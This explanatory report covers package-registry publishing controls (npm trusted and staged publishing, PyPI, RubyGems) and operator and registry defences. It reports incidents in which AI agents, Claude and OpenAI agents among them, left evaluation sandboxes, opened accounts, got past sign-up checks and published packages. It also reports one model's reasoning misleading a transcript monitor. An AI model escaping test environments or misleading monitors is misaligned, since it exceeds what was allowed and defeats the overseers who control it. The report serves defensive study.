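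An agent or a thief that finds a bypass token in a project's files can use it to publish without two-factor authentication. On 19 May 2026, npm cancelled every bypass token that could publish because a worm was spreading through stolen ones, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. Maintainers could then create new ones. Since the end of July, bypass tokens have been unable to create other tokens, add maintainers or change who may publish, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). From around January 2027, GitHub plans to require a person to approve any release submitted with a bypass token.

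### Trusted publishing, step by step

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with proof of where a build is running. On npm, with GitHub as the build service, it works as follows:

1. A maintainer registers a rule in the package's settings. The rule names the GitHub account or organization, the repository and the file that defines the release workflow. It can also name an environment, a set of conditions on GitHub that a job has to meet before it can run.
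2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which identifies the repository, workflow, branch and commit.
3. npm's install and publishing tool sends this identity token to the registry. The registry verifies it and compares it with the rule.
4. If they match, the registry issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The tool uploads the package with this credential.

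Datadog Security Labs describes npm's trusted publishing rule as a policy on who may publish what, and from where. PyPI and RubyGems offer trusted publishing too, and the keys RubyGems issues this way also expire within minutes. With trusted publishing, the project stores no publishing token, so an agent that reads all of its files finds nothing it can use to upload a package directly. An agent on a developer's laptop cannot request a credential either, because npm accepts identity tokens only from the cloud machines of GitHub, GitLab and CircleCI.

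None of these steps checks whether anyone wanted the release. In npm's example configuration, the workflow publishes whenever someone pushes a Git tag that begins with "v" to the repository. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent tags its finished work v2.1.0. If the agent has permission to push the tag and does so, GitHub starts the release workflow, the identity token matches the rule and npm publishes the package.

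Adopting trusted publishing does not disable older ways to publish. According to npm's current documentation, the registry still accepts tokens and manual uploads, although GitHub (2025) wrote when trusted publishing launched on npm that the registry would accept releases only from the authorized workflow. To close the older routes, a maintainer has to select a setting that requires two-factor authentication and disallows tokens, and should also revoke tokens the project no longer needs. If Cline had adopted trusted publishing but left its old token active, the thief could still have used that token.

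The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline moved to trusted publishing after the incident. This removes the kind of token used on 17 February. It would not by itself stop an attacker who got code to run in the nightly release workflow, because that workflow has permission to publish. npm's example configuration now turns off caching in release builds, which would have blocked the suspected attack route.

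### When the workflow itself is the way in

On 1 June 2026, an attacker used trusted publishing to release malicious versions of npm packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that the attacker controlled a maintainer's GitHub account. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, counts at least 32 affected packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

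Red Hat had protected its main branch, the official version of the code, so that nobody could change it without a review. The attacker instead created temporary branches, some of which lasted about a second, and put their own release workflow in each. npm accepted the releases because the workflow's file name matched the one in the publishing rule. It did not check the branch or what the workflow did.

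Outsiders cannot see Red Hat's rule, but BoostSecurity inferred from these releases that it named no environment. PyPI's trusted publishing also has no field for the branch, so PyPI projects can be vulnerable to the same problem.

If the publishing rule names only a workflow file, a coding agent that can edit that file on a side branch could publish from there without review. A team may have let the agent push to side branches assuming that nothing there takes effect until a person reviews it. An agent trying to repair a broken release workflow might publish this way by accident.

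The attacker also added files to working branches. These files would run malware when a developer opened the project in an editor or in Claude Code, even if no one installed a package. Khan told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs, or personal access tokens, let a program act on GitHub in a user's name.

npm refuses identity tokens from some workflows that strangers can start. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that these now include workflows that run when someone comments on an issue, in addition to a type that runs on outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions. GitHub also planned to block the pull-request type by default in public repositories from 2 December 2026. These rules help when an agent reads strangers' text in the workflow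 that publishes. They would not have protected Cline, whose triage workflow ran when someone opened an issue and whose publishing tokens were in a different workflow.

### The npm flaw of October 2026

*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) describes another weakness, found by the company Bloom Security. npm had recorded a trusted repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. A stranger who registered that name could then publish the package without stealing anything.

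Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had more than a million downloads a month. It tested the attack only on a package and repositories that its researchers controlled, and nobody knows whether an attacker had used it. The flaw affected rules that nobody had yet used to publish, because npm did not tie a rule to the permanent number until the first successful release. Such rules could go unnoticed for a long time because npm does not check a rule when a maintainer saves it.

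GitHub also stops strangers from registering some abandoned names, including those of repositories that people had copied more than 100 times in the week before the owner's account was renamed or deleted. Bloom says it had already excluded packages protected this way.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce the fix until 2 October. Each new rule now expires unless someone publishes under it within 48 hours. GitHub had acted on the same problem elsewhere in April, when it announced that it was adding permanent numbers to the identity that its workflows present to cloud providers (GitHub, 2026). Without those numbers, a new owner of a recycled name might gain access.

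An agent that renamed or deleted a repository during a clean-up could have exposed a package to this flaw without changing anything on npm. The 48-hour limit now leaves very little time for that to happen.

### A person's approval

GitHub can hold a release job until somebody approves it. The maintainer creates an environment that requires approval and names that environment in the trusted publishing rule. GitHub enforces the environment's conditions, and npm checks that the job ran in it. An environment can also restrict publishing to protected branches. BoostSecurity recommends this restriction as the one control that would have tied Red Hat's releases to a trusted branch.

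Requiring approval for a publishing job is useful only if the agent cannot give that approval itself. An agent using a maintainer's GitHub credentials may be able to do whatever the maintainer can, possibly including approving the job or relaxing the conditions on it. Giving the agent a separate account with fewer permissions avoids this.

npm's staged publishing asks for approval later, after the build. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the workflow uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. According to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* (2026), any type of token can add a package to the queue. An agent with the project's files might therefore be able to submit a release, but a workflow's identity token cannot approve one.

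Since September, new trusted publishing rules on npm have allowed only staging unless the maintainer also permits direct publishing. npm scans each staged package for malware and disables the approval button until the scan finishes (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

Staging has three gaps:

- A package can have up to ten trusted publishing rules, and a release needs to match only one. If nine allow only staging and the tenth allows direct publishing, a workflow that matches the tenth can skip the approval.
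- Rules created before 20 May 2026 still allow direct publishing, so older projects are not protected until their maintainers make a change.
- The package must already exist, according to npm's documentation. A maintainer therefore cannot stage the first version of a new package, and staging would not stop an agent that publishes under a new name from an account of its own.

The approver can download and inspect the staged package, but npm also lets maintainers approve several packages with one confirmation, which makes careful inspection less likely. A quick look at the queue can still help. Cline's maintainers could have been suspicious of a release at 3:26 a.m. that none of them had started, even if they hadn't read its code.

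Both forms of approval work only if maintainers switch them on. In August, InfoQ (2026) described staged and trusted publishing as npm's strongest protections but noted that they were optional and unevenly adopted.

Maintainers also get conflicting advice about where to publish from. GitHub recommends trusted publishing from a build workflow, followed by approval of the staged release. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, ranks publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor authentication, as the most secure method. It recommends this method for security-critical libraries with few maintainers because it has fewer hidden parts that can go wrong.

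The case for publishing from the maintainer's own computer is weaker if a coding agent also works there. Zorz reports Bloom's estimate, based on data from dozens of organizations, that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Any of these could tamper with a package the developer builds there, and the second factor would not reveal the tampering. GitHub's method seems better for such a developer, as long as the approval comes from a device the agent cannot use.

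### Signed records of origin

When a public project uses trusted publishing from GitHub or GitLab, npm automatically attaches a signed provenance record showing which repository, branch and commit the package came from. The record does not prevent a release, and it helps only if someone later checks that the details look right.

The malicious Red Hat packages had valid records that correctly named the temporary branches. Anyone who checked the branch could have seen that something was wrong, but a check that the package came from Red Hat's repository would have passed. In September 2026, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with a valid record. A package published through the October flaw would also have had a valid record, but that record would have named the attacker's repository.

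The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland makes a similar objection, citing an attack on axios, a JavaScript library. The attacker had taken over a maintainer's logged-in session, so a record of origin would have named the right person. The record for an agent's mistaken release would likewise show the correct project and workflow, because the package did come from there.

These records are more useful for investigations. npm has removed the malicious versions of Red Hat's packages, but their records remain in a permanent public log, and each links to a particular commit. An operator who suspects that an agent published a package could use its record to find the change that started the release. The record shows where the package was built, but not whether a person or an agent decided to publish it.

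### Container registries

Similar controls exist for container images. Docker Hub issues access tokens with different levels of permission. GitHub's container registry accepts a temporary token that GitHub creates for each workflow job, so a project does not have to store a password. Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud container registries can accept a workflow's signed identity, much as npm does. A project that wants a person to approve its images can add an approval step to the build system, before the upload.

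A mistaken upload can have a wider effect on a container registry than on npm, PyPI or RubyGems, where a new release leaves older versions unchanged. An agent that can upload container images can usually also move an existing tag to a new image, and people who request that tag then get the agent's image without having asked for an update. Publishers can reduce this risk by making tags immutable where the registry allows it.

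### The controls in three situations

The table assumes that each control has no exceptions, such as a forgotten token or a more permissive publishing rule.

| Control | An agent publishes by mistake | An agent is misled by text it reads | A publishing token is stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limited by package and lifetime | Does not stop it, but protects other packages | Does not stop it, but protects other packages | Limits the thief to certain packages until the token expires |
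| Two-factor confirmation of each upload | Stops it unless a person confirms | Stops it unless a person confirms | Stops the thief, unless the token bypasses the check |
| Trusted publishing, with tokens disallowed | Stops it only if the agent cannot start the release workflow | Stops it only if the agent cannot start or alter the release workflow | Makes the token useless for publishing, but a stolen GitHub credential may work |
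| Approval in the build system | Stops it if only a person can approve | Stops it if only a person can approve | Does not stop it, because the thief uploads without the build system |
| Staged release, with direct publishing disallowed | Holds the release until a maintainer approves it | Holds the release until a maintainer approves it | Lets the thief submit a release at most |
| Signed record of origin | Does not stop it, but helps to trace it | Does not stop it, but helps to trace it | Does not stop it, but a missing record can warn users who check |

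## Agents that open their own accounts

Restricting publishing tokens works when an agent uses someone's existing right to publish. Claude and the OpenAI agents published from accounts they had just opened, so their packages would have reached PyPI and RubyGems even if Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted every token they owned.

The operator and the registry could each have stopped a new account from publishing. The operator controls the agent's network connection and instructions, and the registry controls the sign-up page. The operator is better placed to intervene because it knows it is running an agent and what the task is, while the registry sees only another new user.

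### What an operator can do

| Measure | PyPI upload | RubyGems uploads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network rule that allows downloads only | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped them | Agents cannot use live websites that need a login or a form |
| Read-only package proxy as the only way out | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped them | Another server to maintain and defend |
| Private test registry, with the real one blocked | Would have kept the package from strangers | Would have kept the packages private, but not answered the agents' questions | Work to set up, and a thin copy looks fake |
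| Isolation check before each run | Would have found the open connection | Probably no help, if registry access was intended | Time, but no realism |
| Live monitoring | Could have ended the run early | Could have, if it counted uploads across runs | False alarms end good runs |
| Scope stated in the prompt | Often worked in Anthropic's replays | Unknown, because the prompts are not public | Little, though it may narrow what a test measures |

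An outbound network rule determines which outside connections a machine may open. The strictest version blocks everything except a short list of addresses. For a coding agent, that list usually has to include a package registry. The same site may handle downloads, sign-ups and uploads, so the rule also has to distinguish between kinds of request. Programs normally use a GET request to fetch a file and a different kind, usually POST, to submit a form or a package, so a filter can allow the first and block the second. Registry traffic is encrypted, so the filter has to run on a gateway that can decrypt it.

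A rule allowing only downloads would have blocked Claude from opening a mailbox, submitting PyPI's sign-up form and uploading the package. It would not have interfered with the exercise, since nobody had meant the machines to be online.

The RubyGems case is harder because blocking uploads would have left the agents unable to answer their question about a council meeting. They probably used the registry because they could not open ordinary websites. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task, and it now asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it. An operator that blocks uploads should therefore also supply the information, through a search tool or saved copies of the pages. Saved pages make a test repeatable, but they do not show how an agent copes with live sites.

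The same kind of rule would have helped RubyDoc.info, the documentation service whose servers the agents used. According to *RubyGems May Attack* (Adlam, 2026), the service ran the gems' code in a container with network access, so the code could still fetch websites. Generating documentation seldom requires the internet, and a service that runs strangers' code can usually block outgoing traffic while that code runs.

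A read-only package proxy reduces the need to inspect traffic. The agent's machine can reach only the proxy, which fetches packages from the public registry and cannot upload any to it. The operator also gets a log of what the agents requested.

However, somebody has to maintain the proxy. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the developers of Gemstash, a proxy for Ruby gems, fixed eight security flaws in a November release. The worst, which had the highest possible severity score, let people run code on the proxy without logging in. The RubyGems team will still accept fixes for Gemstash but plans no new features.

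A proxy can also stop a release delay from working. Ruby's Bundler gets a version's age from the registry, and *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) explains that Bundler allows a version through when the source gives no publication time. Some private registries and older gem servers don't provide one. Agents that can write to the proxy may also use it for other purposes. According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI's agents left messages on the company's own package server.

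A private test registry is a less restrictive solution, because the agent can publish but nobody outside the test can install the package. The operator fills the registry with copies of real packages and erases it after the run. This would have suited the PyPI exercise especially well. Anthropic considers it plausible, but has not confirmed, that the designers meant players to register the missing package. If so, a sealed exercise would have needed a registry for them to use. In Anthropic's replays, Claude sometimes looked for a simulated place to publish after learning that the real host was live.

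A convincing copy of the registry is hard to make. A capable model would recognize a registry with 200 packages and no history as a test, and its behavior there might be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. The operator also has to block the real registry, or an agent may find that too.

### Checking, watching and setting limits

Anthropic and Irregular each had reason to think that the PyPI exercise was offline, and neither checked. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analyzing its configuration and then by trying to get out, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.

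That procedure is much more demanding than the July exercise required. Trying once to load an outside web page from each machine would have revealed the problem there. The procedure is meant for cases like OpenAI's break-out in July, when the models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw. It would not have prevented the British incident, because AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

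Live monitoring is meant to catch problems that the check misses. Claude took more than 1,300 actions between reaching the internet and uploading the package, so even a slow monitor would have had time to intervene. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, to detect when a model probes its test environment aggressively or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

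Anthropic asks partners to monitor the model's thinking, its actions and its network traffic. Judging these separately makes sense because Claude's written reasoning misled a monitor that read the PyPI transcript. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a test machine contacts a registry's sign-up page does not depend on the model's explanations.

To catch the RubyGems uploads, a monitor would also have needed to look across runs, because one agent uploading one gem might pass as part of a programming task, while more than 2,000 uploads in two days would not. Such monitoring also produces false alarms, and if a monitor ends a run because of a harmless request, the evaluators learn less about what the model can do.

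The easiest measure is to state the limits in the prompt. Anthropic advises evaluators to specify the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase limits as instructions rather than descriptions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection is open, but the description would then be false, as it was in July, and the model would have to decide what else in the prompt is untrue.

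In the replays, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns, so a prompt is a poor substitute for closing the connection. But a prompt takes almost no effort to add, and it is also useful in ordinary work, where an operator can tell a coding agent not to open accounts or publish anything without asking.

### What the companies have changed

After the incidents, Anthropic paused cyber evaluations of its unreleased models by outside organizations, and briefly paused its own. It resumed both with the new measures in place and moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It also searched recent internal evaluations and found several faulty configurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. It has asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the practices on isolation, monitoring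 and scope.

Since the spring, Anthropic has also worked to make its own computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. This could not have stopped the PyPI upload, which came from an environment that Irregular supplied. The commitments from partners are therefore the most directly relevant to the incident, and outsiders have no public way to check whether partners keep them.

These practices cover cybersecurity evaluations. The OpenAI agents on RubyGems were apparently looking up facts, so similar rules at OpenAI would not have covered them. For its own models, Anthropic has also added a version of the classifier to higher-risk training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching a model to evade it. Some of those environments were still paused on 31 August. Anthropic plans to extend its guidance for partners beyond evaluations.

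Less is public about the other two companies. Anthropic wrote in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Irregular has also promised a white paper. In its statement on the RubyGems episode, as reported in The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026), OpenAI described no change to how its agents reach the internet.

### What a registry can do at sign-up

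Registries cannot rely on every operator to take these precautions, and they had reasons to screen new accounts long before agents could open them. In June 2024, PyPI stopped accepting outlook.com and hotmail.com addresses because a malware campaign had used them to register accounts in bulk. PyPI could only block addresses by domain, so it could not tell a throwaway address from a real one at a large provider.

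PyPI replaced its Outlook ban with a narrower check in autumn 2026. PyPI's *Checking email reputation, and allowing Outlook again* (2026) explains that the registry now uses an outside service, UserCheck, to determine whether an address is disposable. If UserCheck reports that a whole domain exists to supply disposable addresses, PyPI bans the domain automatically. In about the first month, PyPI blocked 62 domains and rejected more than 120 attempts to use disposable addresses at otherwise acceptable domains.

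It is unclear whether this check would have stopped Claude. In July, Claude used a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked and that Anthropic has not named. The check looks for disposable addresses, not for a person behind the address, so an ordinary free mailbox passes. Claude was delayed most by other email providers that required a phone number. If anyone had been watching the run, that delay could have led them to intervene.

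RubyGems also had an email confirmation step, but Kitts and colleagues found that the agents got past it and opened a large number of accounts. The agents probably exploited the account-handling flaw described in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. Mensfeld fixed that flaw and a related one.

RubyGems also kept registration closed while it tightened its limits on how many accounts one source can open in a given time, according to the status messages copied in IsDown's *temporarily disabling new user registrations* (2026). Limiting new accounts makes more sense here than limiting uploads per account. Mend.io's estimate of thousands of accounts and tens of thousands of packages works out at roughly ten packages per account, and many honest publishers might upload that many.

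After registration reopened on 16 May, the agents published 88 more packages in about a month. They had earlier published more than 2,000 in two days. The new limits may have caused the drop, or the agents may have had fewer questions to answer. It is not public whether they used new accounts or ones that RubyGems had missed. A rate limit would not have stopped Claude, which opened one PyPI account and uploaded three versions of one package.

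Registries could also impose a waiting period during which a new account cannot publish, or can publish only to a queue that scanners can read but install tools cannot. A queue would have blocked the RubyGems route, because RubyDoc.info would not have processed the gems and the agents could not have downloaded the results. It would have helped the victims at PyPI less, because all 15 systems that ran Claude's package probably belonged to security companies, whose scanners might have run it from the queue too. A waiting period would also make new developers wait several days to share their first library.

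Neither PyPI's October change nor the measures RubyGems announced in May included a waiting period. In July, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026), but this protects old releases of established projects and has no effect on a new account with a new package.

Identity checks would be the strongest barrier at sign-up. A registry could ask for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, and an agent acting alone would usually have none of these. An agent using its operator's details would pass, but the registry would then know whom to contact. The checks would be a heavy burden for PyPI's small staff, and PyPI would have to store personal documents that thieves would want.

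As a much lighter measure, the registry could ask automated publishers to label their accounts as automated and name a responsible company. But some may not comply. Szell (2026) reported that sign-up attempts by AI bots at datasci.social, a small Mastodon server, had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. The server added a rule that only humans may join, though Szell expected the bots to ignore it.

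A label would still help with operators that want to cooperate, provided the registry can verify it. A confirmed contact at OpenAI would have helped RubyGems more than the "oai" in the names of hundreds of gems. The Pioneer reports that RubyGems says it aims to prevent abuse whether people or automated tools are responsible. That rule is sensible for deciding what to remove, but knowing the operator gives a registry one more way to stop the uploads.

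### Newcomers and people who want to stay anonymous

Sign-up barriers hinder honest publishers more than attackers, because an attacker can expect some registrations to fail and keep trying, while a newcomer may give up. Open registries let a teenager, or a programmer whose government would object to the work, publish code without anyone's permission. A phone or document check would exclude people without a suitable phone or papers, and it would prevent anyone from publishing under an untraceable pseudonym.

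The record supports this objection. PyPI banned two of Microsoft's email domains for 28 months and acknowledges that the ban blocked legitimate users. At RubyGems, nobody could register for four days. The Linux distribution Arch has gone further by asking newcomers to its code server to apply for an account by email because of spam, according to a notice above Runge's *Adapt to new Ruby package guidelines*. Somebody has to read these applications, which a capable agent can also write.

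One reply is that an open registry must also protect the people who install from it, and that without a narrow check it may end up imposing a broad ban in an emergency. PyPI's reputation check supports this, since it let Outlook users back in. However, the check also turns away people who use disposable addresses for privacy, to avoid being traced or having their details sold to advertisers. PyPI says the overwhelming majority of addresses pass, but it has not published how many of the rejected ones belonged to honest users. Those users can appeal through its support pages.

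A registry can also restrict new accounts without checking who owns them. For example, it could impose a short wait before a new account's first package becomes installable, whether the author is named or pseudonymous. Identity checks are harder to justify on the evidence from 2026, because they would permanently burden every new publisher in response to two incidents that the operators could have prevented with a network rule.

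### Telling the registry

An operator that discovers its agent has published a package can give the registry information the registry cannot get any other way: which accounts and packages were involved, what the code was for and where any stolen data went. The registry can then look for packages it missed, block the names and correct its public warnings.

Anthropic had told PyPI about its package and supplied technical details by 30 July, when it published its account. PyPI had quarantined the package 12 days before that date, so the notice came too late to prevent any installs from the registry, but it could still help PyPI connect the package with its source. A notice to a registry does little for the public unless someone also updates the advisory, and the public advisory did not name an Anthropic agent until 41 days after Anthropic published its account.

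RubyGems had apparently received no such notice from OpenAI when Kitts and colleagues published their report, possibly because OpenAI could not find the uploads in its own records. A company can notify others about what its agents publish only if it keeps a searchable record of it.

Neither Anthropic's July post nor OpenAI's reported statement mentions an obligation to inform a registry. Anthropic's published practices for outside testers require a monitor to alert a person and end the exercise, but include no step for notifying a registry or anyone else affected. Such a step would be easy to add, since PyPI has a reporting form and Haught (2025) asks people to email the RubyGems security team about anything suspicious.

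A fixed notification deadline would be reasonable, starting when the operator identifies the package rather than when it finishes investigating. Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organizations the following Monday. Three days is quick for corporate disclosure, but stolen credentials may still work over a weekend.

A company may hesitate to report a package because early facts can be wrong, or because a public announcement could expose the victim. A private message to the registry's security team avoids most of that risk. The message can give just the package name, the upload time and a contact for questions, and the company can send corrections later.
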